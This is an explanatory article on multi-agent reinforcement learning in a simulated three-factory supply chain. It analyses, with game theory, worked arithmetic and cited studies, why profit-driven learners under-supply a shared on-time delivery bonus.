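# Why profit-maximising learning agents under-supply a shared objective such as on-time delivery, and what can be done about it

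## What is the problem, and what does it look like in a supply chain?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When several such programs act in the same environment, each with its own reward, they can settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they need be. Shared objectives such as on-time delivery tend to suffer, because every participant benefits from them but no single participant has much reason to contribute. Economists and political scientists described this pattern among farmers, firms and citizens long before anyone trained software in groups.

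*Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) shows the pattern in a small simulated supply chain. Three factories, each controlled by its own learning program, bought parts from two suppliers. One supplier was cheap but fell behind when orders piled up, while the other charged more than twice as much and had spare capacity. Each factory's reward combined its own profit with a bonus that all three received whenever the chain shipped enough orders on time. The factories learned to concentrate their orders on the cheap supplier, and they received the bonus less often than they could have.

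### Seven days in the supply chain

Two suppliers make parts, three factories assemble the parts into items, and three retailers order the items. A factory can buy from either supplier, but each retailer can buy only from its own factory, so the factories never compete for customers. They affect one another through the supplier capacity they share and through the punctuality of the whole chain.

One step of the simulation covers seven days. On day 1 the factories order parts. The suppliers make and deliver the parts after a delay that depends on how much the factories have ordered and how much each supplier can produce in a day. Assembly takes one more day. The retailers' orders arrive on day 2, so the factories have to order parts using only a forecast of the week's demand. From day 3 to day 7 the factories ship items as early as they can, but only items that leave on day 3 count as on time.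 Orders that a factory cannot fill become back orders for later weeks, and surplus items go into stock. A full run, or episode, lasts 52 steps, about a year.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Selling price of an item | 10 |
| Price of a part, cheap supplier | 2 |
| Price of a part, expensive supplier | 5 |
| Storage charge per item in stock | 1 |
| Daily capacity, cheap supplier | 100 parts |
| Daily capacity, expensive supplier | 450 parts |
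| Weekly demand at each factory | 100 ± 50, all values equally likely |
| Largest weekly order from one factory to one supplier | 99 parts |
| Target for the order fulfilment ratio | 0.8 |

The order fulfilment ratio is the number of orders shipped on time divided by the total number of orders. Akatsuka and colleagues compute it for the supply chain as a whole.

Average demand across the three factories is 300 items a week. The expensive supplier can make parts for all of them in one day, while the cheap supplier needs three. If the cheap supplier works all seven days, it can make 700 parts a week, more than twice the average demand. It has enough capacity for an average week, but it is slow, so a factory that relies on it at the same time as the other two risks getting its parts too late for day 3. The paper does not specify the order in which an overloaded supplier serves the factories,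 so it is unclear how the delay is divided among them.

### The chain as a Markov game

In reinforcement learning, each factory is an *agent*, a program that observes its surroundings, acts and collects a reward. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A factory's action each week is a pair of whole numbers, the quantities of parts it orders from each supplier. Its observation is a list of about 175 numbers describing the suppliers' state, its own state, the demand forecast and the week of the year. The list omits the other factories' stocks, so a factory detects the other factories only through their effect on the suppliers and on the shared bonus.

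Researchers generally model an agent that acts alone as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The model also assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that this assumption rules out an environment containing other agents who adapt.

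A *Markov game* makes room for them. Several agents act at once in every step, and what happens next depends on all their actions together. Akatsuka and colleagues write the game as the tuple

$$\langle N, S, \{A^i\}, P, \{r^i\}, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, in this case three, and $S$ is the set of possible states of the whole chain. $A^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions, and $r^i$ is the reward of agent $i$, which likewise depends on everyone's actions. The aim of agent $i$ is a policy that makes its own discounted total reward as large as possible on average:

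$$J^i = \sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. Littman suggests reading it as the probability that the game continues after the current move. In his test, a simple soccer game, he set it to 0.9, so a goal ten moves away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. Akatsuka and colleagues do not report their value, although it affects how much a factory loses when a sale slips into a later week.

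The objective $J^i$ does not include the other agents' rewards, so whether the agents' interests agree or conflict depends on how their rewards are related. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cooperative games, in which all agents receive the same reward, from competitive games, in which the rewards sum to zero and one agent's gain is another's loss. *Mixed-motive* games lie between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings* gives families, sports teams and workplaces as everyday examples. Mixed-motive games belong to the wider class of *general-sum* games, in which one agent's gain need not be another's loss. The factories' game is mixed-motive because all three gain when the chain delivers on time, but each gains more if the other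 two bear the expense.

### What earns a factory its reward

Every week factory $i$ receives

$$r^i_t = 0.5\, r^{p,i}_t + 0.5\, r^{OFR}_t .$$

The profit score $r^{p,i}_t$ depends on the factory's own books:

$$r^{p,i}_t = \frac{1}{300}\left(10\,N^{ship,i}_t - 2\,a^{i,0}_t - 5\,a^{i,1}_t - I^i_t - 400\right),$$

where $N^{ship,i}_t$ is the number of items the factory ships, $a^{i,0}_t$ and $a^{i,1}_t$ are the parts it orders from the cheap and the expensive supplier, and $I^i_t$ is its stock. The constants 400 and 300 only rescale the result; Akatsuka and colleagues tuned them to keep the score roughly between 0 and 1.

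The punctuality bonus $r^{OFR}_t$ equals 1 if the order fulfilment ratio of the whole chain is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. In any given week, all three factories receive the same bonus, regardless of which one shipped late or paid for the faster parts.

The agents neglect punctuality even though every factory's reward includes it at the same weight as profit. The factories receive a bonus only if the on-time ratio reaches the target. A ratio of 0.79 earns nothing, just like a ratio of 0.10, so an improvement that stops short of the target brings no reward to anyone. The profit score also contains no penalty for lateness. A late item still sells for 10 when it leaves the factory, so apart from discounting and orders still open at the end of the year, the factory loses little by shipping it late. Lateness hurts a factory mainly through the bonus, which depends on all three factories.

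Some arithmetic with the published parameters gives a sense of the sums involved. Moving one part from the cheap supplier to the expensive one costs a factory 3, which takes 0.01 off its profit score and 0.005 off its reward. The bonus adds 0.5 to the reward of each factory, or 1.5 across the chain. The following table works the formula through for an idealised week in which a factory buys 100 parts, sells 100 items and holds no stock. (The cap of 99 parts per supplier puts the top and bottom rows just out of reach, but the difference is negligible.)

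| Parts from cheap / expensive supplier | Profit score | Reward if the chain misses the target | Reward if the chain meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

A factory picks its own row. The column depends on all three factories together.

### Private costs and shared benefits

Suppose the chain meets its target when every factory splits its orders evenly, and misses it when every factory buys only cheap parts. Each factory earns 0.92 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so all three do better if they all split. But a factory that bought only cheap parts while the other two kept the chain above 0.8 would earn 1.17. A factory that split its orders while the others did not would earn 0.42 if the chain still missed the target.

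In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit to others that an agent's own reward does not include. An order placed with the cheap supplier creates an externality because it can delay parts for the other two factories, and the factory that placed the order does not pay for their delay. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes the same problem in a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he loses only a fraction of what he gains. Every herdsman reasons the same way and adds animals, and the pasture is ruined. Hardin extended the argument to pollution, where a factory owner on a river bank puts waste into water that others use.

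A factory that earns 1.17 at the others' expense is *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the cost to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem*, an incentive to free-ride can arise when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member's own contribution is likely to cost that member more than it returns, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others contribute. The entry adds that this incentive may leave a good under-supplied, because some members contribute and others do not, or may prevent the good from being produced at all. In the second case there is a free-rider problem but nobody is free-riding, because there is no shared benefit to enjoy. Three factories that all buy cheap parts and forgo the bonus are in that position.

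Situations in which each agent does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated, are called *social dilemmas*. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a precise version for two players who can each cooperate or defect. It needs four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and $S$ for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma when

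$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and when, in addition, either $T > R$ or $P > S$. The condition $T > R$ represents greed, since exploiting a cooperator pays better than joining in. The condition $P > S$ represents fear, since cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating at all. This version is a little wider than the everyday definition, because it admits games in which only one of the two motives is present.

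The factories' four rewards (0.92, 0.67, 1.17 and 0.42) satisfy all these inequalities, but this is not enough to show that the factories face the textbook prisoner's dilemma. The comparison leaves out the case in which a single factory's orders decide whether the chain reaches 0.8. In that case, paying for faster parts can be worth the money.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* explains that mutual defection is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and all the agents might prefer to leave it if they could change their policies together. Agents that keep adjusting their behaviour may also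 never reach one. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general impossibility result about this, and calls the Nash equilibrium an incomplete description of where agents' behaviour can end up in the long run.

### From meadows to Markov games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a clear statement of the underlying idea to David Hume. He observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued more generally that members of a large group who all want the same outcome will not contribute to it unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate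 inducement. He therefore rejected the common assumption among social scientists that groups act in their common interest because individuals act in theirs.

Olson made an exception for small groups, which would include a chain with three factories. He wrote that small groups may well provide some of what they need, but in most cases they stop before the level that would be best for the group. His later encyclopedia article, *collective action* (2008), explains that a member who acts for the group gets only a share of the benefit, a tenth in a group of ten identical members. By the same reasoning, a factory that secures the bonus keeps a substantial share, a third (0.5 out of 1.5). Olson also thought that small groups could eventually bargain their way to the best joint outcome, but the factories in the experiment have no way to bargain.

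The mathematics developed separately. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Lloyd Shapley introduced the model, which he called stochastic games, and proved that two-player zero-sum versions have an equilibrium. Fink later extended this result to general-sum games with many players. Littman brought the model to machine learning in 1994, but solved only the case of two players with opposite interests, and acknowledged that this restriction makes it impossible to study cooperation. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* he recalls that he had expected to deal with the general-sum case by the next deadline. It turned out to be far more subtle, and he doubts whether anyone can solve it in a meaningful way.

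Leibo and colleagues joined the two lines of work in 2017 with the *sequential social dilemma*, a Markov game whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Their central point was that in realistic settings cooperation is a property of a policy, and usually a matter of degree, whereas in the classic matrix games it is a single move. The supply chain simulation, for example, has no single "cooperate" action. A factory places orders every week for a year, and one that habitually buys 40 parts from the expensive supplier contributes more to punctuality than one that buys 10. Leibo and colleagues also shifted the question from what agents ought to do in such games to what they learn to do, and found, among other things, that scarcity made their agents more aggressive.

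### What the factories learned

Akatsuka and colleagues studied that question by training each of their factories with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that uses two neural networks. One estimates how much long-run reward an action will bring, and the other chooses actions and is adjusted towards those with higher estimates. Each factory was an *independent learner*, meaning that it improved its own policy from its own reward and treated the other factories as part of its environment. That environment kept changing because the other factories were learning too. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity and describe it as one of the main difficulties when agents learn in groups.

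Akatsuka and colleagues ran training for 500 episodes and repeated it ten times with different random seeds. Over the last 25 episodes, the factories' average reward was 0.505, with a standard deviation of 0.025. They bought mostly from the cheap supplier. The small spread suggests that the outcome was not due to one unlucky run, at least for the single set of prices, capacities and weights tested.

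This behaviour fits the incentives. While the chain is well short of 0.8, a factory that switches some of its orders to the expensive supplier loses profit at once and still earns no bonus, so it learns to switch back. The factories would have to switch together to discover that punctuality is profitable, and that would happen in training only by chance.

The size of the loss is harder to determine. Akatsuka and colleagues did not compute what a central planner controlling all three factories could achieve, so we can't compare the 0.505 with the best possible result. A better result was certainly attainable, since the same factories reached 0.617, not counting incentive payments, once an additional agent paid them to change their purchases. The idealised table above also suggests room for improvement, since factories that split their orders evenly and met the target would earn 0.92. But that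 figure excludes storage costs and swings in demand, and it depends on an even split being enough to reach 0.8.

A more awkward gap is that the paper includes no run in which every factory was trained on the combined reward of all three, a common benchmark called a team reward. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from self-interest and how much from poor learning. There is reason to suspect that poor learning played some part. In the idealised table, a factory that buys only cheap parts and never gets the bonus still earns 0.67, well above what the trained factories managed. Storage and unfilled orders presumably explain part of the difference. But 500 episodes of 52 weeks give each factory only 26,000 weekly decisions to learn from, whereas Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps. The bonus also jumps from nothing to its full value at a threshold,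 so a factory below it gets little indication of how to improve. Factories trained on a team reward might have had the same difficulty.

We also can't tell from the published numbers how often the chain met its target. Akatsuka and colleagues plot the profit score and the bonus separately but tabulate only their weighted sum. Its average of 0.505 could mean a profit score of 1.01 and no bonus, or a profit score of 0.51 and a bonus every other week. The team did not check whether any factory could have gained by changing its policy while the other two kept theirs, so we don't know whether the ten training runs behind the 0.505 ended at a Nash equilibrium.

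## Are the factories in a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Whether the three factories are in one depends on how punctuality affects their rewards. If they are rewarded only for profit, there is no dilemma among them. If their rewards rise steadily with the on-time ratio, they can be in a prisoner's dilemma. Akatsuka and colleagues instead gave a fixed bonus for reaching a target, which generally creates a different game. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, and the difficulty is for the factories to reach it.

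The difference is easy to calculate for a simplified week. Suppose every retailer orders exactly 100 items, the factories hold no stock, and late items still sell at full price. Each factory starts by ordering its 100 parts from the cheap supplier, and can then *move* some of that order to the expensive one. The calculation uses the experiment's prices, weights and target, but it is not part of the experiment and leaves out much of the simulation.

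### Profit alone

Without a bonus, moving a part costs a factory 3 and earns it nothing. Buying cheap is then the best choice for each factory and for the three together. They would lose by cooperating, so this is not a social dilemma.

Late deliveries harm the retailers. This is an externality on outsiders, like the waste from Hardin's riverside factory. The factories have nothing to gain from agreeing with each other to deliver on time, so the retailers would have to change the factories' incentives, for example by charging for late delivery.

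All this assumes that lateness costs the factories nothing. If retailers cancelled late orders, a factory would lose sales whenever the other two crowded the cheap supplier, so the factories would harm one another as well. The simulation has only a weak version of this effect, through discounting and orders left open at the end of the year.

### A reward that rises with punctuality

Now suppose that each part a factory moves costs that factory $c$ and adds $b$ to the reward of every factory, including its own. If factory $i$ moves $x_i$ parts, its reward is

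$$r^i = r_0 - c\,x_i + b\sum_j x_j .$$

Moving one more part changes the factory's own reward by $b - c$ and the total reward of all $n$ factories by $nb - c$. The factories are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when

$$b < c < nb .$$

If $b$ exceeds $c$, each factory moves parts out of self-interest. If $c$ exceeds $nb$, moving parts is not worthwhile even for the group.

With the experiment's prices and weights, $c$ is 0.005. Suppose the bonus grew in proportion to the on-time ratio and reached its full value of 0.5 at the target of 0.8, which here means 240 punctual items. As long as the cheap supplier is overloaded, each part moved makes one more item punctual, so each factory gains $b = 0.5/240$, or about 0.0021, and the three together gain about 0.0063. The cost of 0.005 is more than one factory's gain but less than the combined gain, so the factories would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

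The dilemma would be a narrow one. If the bonus were half the on-time ratio, with no cap at the target, $b$ would be $0.5/300$ and the group's gain would be exactly 0.005, the same as the cost. Even with the steeper bonus, cooperation is profitable only if all three factories take part. Two factories that moved parts without the third would together gain about 0.0042 per part, less than the cost of 0.005. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an $n$-player prisoner's dilemma must remain one when some players' choices are fixed. The factories' situation would not meet that definition.

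### A bonus for reaching the target

In the experiment, each factory receives its whole bonus, $B = 0.5$, all at once when the chain reaches the target. Let $M$ be the number of parts that must move to reach the target. A single factory would pay to move up to $B/c = 100$ parts to secure its own bonus. The three factories together gain if $M$ is below $nB/c = 300$.

The value of $M$ depends on how many cheap parts arrive in time for shipping on day 3. Akatsuka and colleagues do not say how many days of production count, but one or two would fit their description.

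If one day counts, 100 cheap parts arrive in time and 140 parts must move. No factory can meet the target alone, because each orders only 100 parts. Even if it could, moving 140 would cost it 0.70, more than its bonus of 0.5. So if the others move no parts, each factory does best to move none either. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each factory earns 0.67. But if two factories have moved 93 parts between them, the third gains by moving the remaining 47, which costs 0.235 and secures the bonus. Sharing the move is therefore also an equilibrium, in which each factory earns about 0.93. The third factory is willing to make up the rest once the other two have moved 40 parts.

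If two days count, 200 cheap parts arrive in time and only 40 parts must move. One factory could move them all for 0.20 and still be better off, so "nobody moves" is no longer an equilibrium. But a factory that pays alone earns 0.97 while the other two earn 1.17, so each would prefer one of the others to pay.

The same reasoning gives general conditions for factories that choose their orders without randomising, provided that each orders enough parts to move as many as it is willing to pay for:

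| Parts that must move | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $B/c$ | The chain meets the target, and any division of the $M$ parts is stable |
| Between $B/c$ and $nB/c$ | Nobody moves, or the factories divide the $M$ parts so that none pays more than $B$ |
| More than $nB/c$ | Nobody moves, which is also best for the group |

Economists call a benefit like this a *threshold public good*: everyone receives it if total contributions reach a set level, and otherwise nobody does. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a version in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing, and finds that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to contribute. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) lets people choose how much to give, which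 is closer to the factories' choice. In this model no one can reach the threshold alone, so it is always an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing. Equal contributions are an equilibrium if and only if each person's reward is at least an equal share of the cost. The factories easily meet this condition when 140 parts must move, because the reward is 0.5 and an equal share is 0.23.

An equilibrium may exist and still be hard to reach. Cadsby and Maynes put students in groups of ten and gave each student 10 tokens per round, usually for 25 rounds. In three sessions, the group had to contribute 50 tokens in total for each member to win 11. That reward was a little over twice an equal share of the threshold, a ratio similar to the factories'. The groups reached the threshold in only 2, 1 and 6 of the 25 rounds, and never in the last five. When the reward was 40 tokens, two groups reached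 the threshold in 9 and 15 rounds.

Refunds also affected contributions. With a threshold of 75 tokens and a reward of 10, one group without refunds cut its contributions from an average of 36 tokens in the first five rounds to 2 in the last five. Two groups that got their tokens back after a failure kept contributing between 66 and 74 on average, although they usually fell just short. The factories get no refund on fast parts when the chain misses its target, so they face the harsher version, without refunds. However, three learning programs may behave quite differently from ten students.

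### Stag hunt, chicken and the volunteer's dilemma

The threshold game resembles several textbook games, which is easiest to see if each factory can move only 50 parts or none. The table shows one factory's reward for each choice.

| Other factories that move 50 parts | One day counts: move / stay | Two days count: move / stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.42 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 1.17 |
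| 2 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 1.17 |

When one day counts, a factory gains by moving only if both of the others move too. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A factory has a reason to defect only if it doubts that the others will cooperate. In the terms of the previous section, the game contains fear but no greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies two-player dilemmas with fear alone as stag hunts, those with greed alone as chicken, and those with both as prisoner's dilemmas.

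When two days count, a factory wants to move only if nobody else does. Greed is now the problem, as in *chicken*, where each player wants the other to give way. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) describes the equilibria for two players. In the equilibria without randomising, both players cooperate or both defect in a stag hunt, while exactly one cooperates in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

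The two-day game is more precisely a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one contribution is enough for everyone. A second mover adds nothing, and if all three move, the chain pays for 150 expensive parts when it needs 40. The game therefore fails two of the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues require of a social dilemma. However, both it and the one-day game satisfy the broader $n$-player definition in Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao (2021), *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds*. Under that definition, no player is worse off when others cooperate, defectors in a mixed group earn more than cooperators, and players do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The factories can therefore be in a social dilemma without being in a prisoner's dilemma.

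If factories can move any number of parts, instead of being restricted to 50, two of them can meet the one-day target by moving 70 each. Each pays 0.35 for a bonus of 0.5, and the third factory pays nothing. Du and colleagues use the term *minimum viable coalition* for the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else joins, and note that dilemmas with larger minimum coalitions generally need more coordination. The minimum in the one-day game is two factories, so two must trust each other enough to start, and all three may disagree about which of them can stay out.

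Contributing too much is also a failure. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (Chessa, Chessa and colleagues, 2026), 94 pairs of people sorted virtual rubbish, with a group reward if the pair recycled enough to reach a threshold. Pairs who had briefly met as avatars beforehand recycled less but earned more in total, because they wasted less effort beyond the threshold. Likewise, more orders with the expensive supplier do not always mean that the factories are cooperating better.

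### When factories have to guess

The equilibria so far require each factory to know what the others will order. Factories that cannot tell one another apart, or cannot agree on whose turn it is, may have to randomise their orders. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) gives the condition for such an equilibrium when each person either contributes or does not. The probability that one person's contribution decides the outcome must equal the cost of contributing divided by the benefit.

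In the two-day game, where each factory moves either all 40 parts or none, the cost is 0.2 and the benefit 0.5. The probability that neither of the other two factories pays must therefore be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which happens when each factory pays about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody pays in about a quarter of weeks, so the chain misses its target, and in nearly a third of weeks at least two factories pay for the same improvement. On average each factory earns 0.97, no more than if it paid every week.

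If success needs more than one contributor, there is always a stable equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Nöldeke and Peña show that when the cost of contributing is low enough, there are two more equilibria, and in each of them everyone contributes with the same probability. The higher-probability equilibrium is stable under the standard models of evolutionary game theory, while the lower one is an unstable tipping point. They also prove that if the number of contributors needed stays fixed, the chance of success in the best of these equilibria falls as the group grows. This supports Olson's claim about large groups, at least for people who cannot coordinate their roles.

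Uncertain demand makes the factories' problem even harder, because they must choose their orders before they know what demand will be. In the simulation, total weekly demand ranges from 150 to 450 items, so if one production day counts, between 20 and 260 parts must move. One factory might be willing to pay alone in a quiet week but would need the others in a busy one.

If a factory cannot foresee the exact threshold, moving one more part, which costs 0.005, is worthwhile only if the part has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive for the bonus of 0.5. Akatsuka and colleagues gave the forecast for each retailer an error with a standard deviation of 30 items. Even if each factory sees all three forecasts, its estimate of the required number of parts still has an error with a standard deviation of roughly 33 to 42, depending on how well it uses them. The most useful extra part then has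 about a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive, which is close to break-even, so the equilibrium in which all share either barely holds or disappears. If it disappears, the factories are back in something very like the prisoner's dilemma, although the bonus still has a sharp threshold.

This estimate is rough and ignores stock, but it agrees with a more general result. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that when contributors do not know the cost of the good, they often under-supply it in every Nash equilibrium. For some probability distributions, even a tiny amount of uncertainty causes this under-supply, and it always occurs when the uncertainty is large enough.

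### Labour games

In the simplified week, all three factories order at the same moment. When agents can spread their contributions over time, they can also wait to see whether someone else will do the work. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) models this as a *labour game*, in which a group must complete $U$ units of work within $T$ time steps. At each step, every agent either works, which lowers its own payoff, or idles. If the group does not finish, every agent receives a penalty.

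The central quantity is an agent's *labour capacity*, its failure penalty divided by its cost per unit of work. This is the most units the agent would do alone rather than let the task fail. The equivalent for a factory is $B/c$, or 100 parts. Schiavone and colleagues prove two main results for rational agents that do not know one another's incentives. An agent willing to do the whole job alone puts off working until the last moment, because another agent may do part of it first. An agent whose capacity is smaller than the whole job never contributes.

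For the factories, the second result implies that all of them might contribute when 40 parts must move, and that none would when 140 must move. This is more pessimistic than the equilibrium analysis, in which the factories could also share the 140 parts. The difference arises because the model assumes that an agent starts work only if it and the agents already working can finish the task, so if every agent needs help, none starts. Schiavone and colleagues also analyse "optimistic" agents, which assume that enough others will join, and find that these can complete tasks too large for any one of them.

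They tested the theory with four learning agents trained over about 10,000 games. Each game required 10 to 12 units of work, and the agents' capacities were 12, 12, 6 and 2. The two most capable agents learned to do about half the work each and to finish close to the deadline. The two weaker agents averaged less than one unit per game. A 90 per cent discount on each agent's first unit of work raised the weaker agents' contributions to around one unit per game.

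These experiments support the prediction that agents delay and that weaker ones leave the work to others. They are less informative about the factories' one-day problem, because two of the agents could always have done the whole job alone. Schiavone and colleagues did not report an experiment in which every agent needed help, so the prediction that nobody will start rests on their theory.

### Stock and repeated weeks

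The factories play over many weeks, so they can hold stock, which is a cheaper way to deliver on time. Storing an item costs 1 a week, compared with 3 for moving a part. If 140 items are needed, a factory's equal share costs about 0.08 a week in storage, instead of 0.23 for fast parts. But a factory can't easily build up this stock from cheap parts, because each week it can order at most 99 of them and sells 100 items on average. It would have to buy extra parts from the expensive supplier at least once.

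Stock lowers the cost of cooperation, but the factories still need to cooperate. Each factory can use its reserve only for its own retailer's orders, so in the one-day case it still can't close the gap alone, and "nobody holds stock" remains an equilibrium. Stock also carries over from one week to the next, so after several quiet weeks the factories may hold enough that few parts need to move, and one factory might then pay for those alone.

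Repetition lets factories make their behaviour depend on what happened before. Consider the smooth reward that gave a prisoner's dilemma, and suppose each factory moves its share until another fails to do so, then never moves a part again. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. A factory that defects saves $c - b$ per part once and loses $nb - c$ per part in every later week. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

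$$\gamma \ge \frac{c-b}{(n-1)\,b},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.7. Littman's value of 0.9 would be high enough, but the factories' value is unknown.

The calculation assumes that the game has no fixed end and that the factories can detect a defection. In the experiment, the game ends after 52 weeks, and each agent observes which week it is. No one has a reason to cooperate in the last week of a prisoner's dilemma, so the factories cannot use that week to punish a defection in the week before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier week. This need not happen under the threshold bonus, because sharing the cost can be an equilibrium even in the last week. In the two-day case, the factories could also take turns paying. They would still have to infer one another's orders from the state of the suppliers and the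 bonus.

A single factory has limited power to bring about such an arrangement. Frieswijk and colleagues studied strategies that let one player in a repeated game enforce a fixed linear relation between its own average payoff and that of the others. In the threshold games they examined, no such strategy could hold the others' average payoff at a chosen level. A higher threshold also narrowed the range of generous strategies, in which a player earns no more than the others do on average.

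More generally, *folk theorems* show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in an endlessly repeated game, from full cooperation to almost none. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that when a game has so many equilibria, a reinforcement learning experiment that finds cooperation shows which equilibrium the learning rule selected. The same applies to the factories' failure to cooperate. Their rewards allow better outcomes than the one they reached, so the explanation also has to include how they learned.

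## What does a shared capacity limit add?

Even without a bonus for punctuality, the factories would affect one another, because their orders compete for the cheap supplier's limited capacity.

### How one order delays another

The cheap supplier makes 100 parts a day, so each part takes a hundredth of a day. Suppose each of the three factories orders 80 parts, and the supplier finishes one factory's order before starting the next. If the first factory orders ten more parts, the other factories' 160 parts all arrive a tenth of a day later. That is 16 part-days of delay, all of it borne by the other two factories. If the supplier instead makes the parts in random order, an extra part delays half of the other 240 parts on average, and two-thirds of that delay falls on the other two factories.

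The study of such effects goes back to Naor's 1969 analysis of customers who decide for themselves whether to join a queue, as Baudin, Scarsini and Venel (2023) recount in *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems*. These customers' decisions do not maximise the group's total payoff, because each customer ignores the delay to the others. Hassin showed in 1985 that serving the newest arrival first can correct this. The customer at the back of such a queue delays nobody by staying, so the decision to stay or leave affects only that customer. A supplier seems unlikely to adopt this rule, because new orders would keep pushing the oldest ones further back.

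### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* measures how much a group can lose when its members make self-interested choices. When agents maximise rewards, it is the best achievable social welfare divided by the social welfare of the worst equilibrium. When they minimise costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. A value of 1 means that self-interested choices cause no loss.

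A standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has 100 drivers choosing between two roads that connect the same two places. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. If all 100 take the narrow road, each needs 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 6,000 minutes. If 50 of them took the wide road instead, they would still need 60 minutes each, but the other 50 would need only 30, and the total would fall to 4,500. The price of anarchy is 6,000/4,500, or about 1.33.

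The better arrangement is not stable, because drivers keep switching to the narrow road long after the harm to others exceeds their own gain. With 50 drivers on the narrow road, a driver who joins them saves 29.4 minutes but adds 0.6 minutes to each of their trips, or 30 minutes in total. With 90 drivers already there, the next one saves only 5.4 minutes and adds 54 minutes in total to the others' trips.

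Extra capacity is another way to measure the loss. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) cites a result by Roughgarden and Tardos on road-like networks: the total travel time of drivers in equilibrium is no more than the total for twice as many drivers under a central planner's best plan. In the example, the best plan for 200 drivers puts 50 on the narrow road and 150 on the wide one. It takes 10,500 minutes in total, compared with 6,000 for 100 drivers in equilibrium.

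### Learners that compete for servers

Agents that learn need not be at an equilibrium, so researchers often assume something weaker, *no-regret learning*. An agent's regret after $T$ steps is

$$\text{Reg}_T = \max_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(j) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action it took at step $t$ and $u_t(j)$ is the reward that action $j$ would have earned at that step. In no-regret learning, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero or below, so in the long run the agent does at least as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight. The comparison keeps the history as it actually happened. It does not ask how the other agents or the queues would have developed if the agent had always chosen $j$.

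When rounds are independent, many price-of-anarchy bounds also apply to no-regret learners. Gaitonde and Tardos give the example of the morning rush hour, where Monday's traffic jam clears before Tuesday. Late orders, however, carry over and compete with new ones. A backlog can then grow without limit, which raises the question of how much capacity is needed to prevent this.

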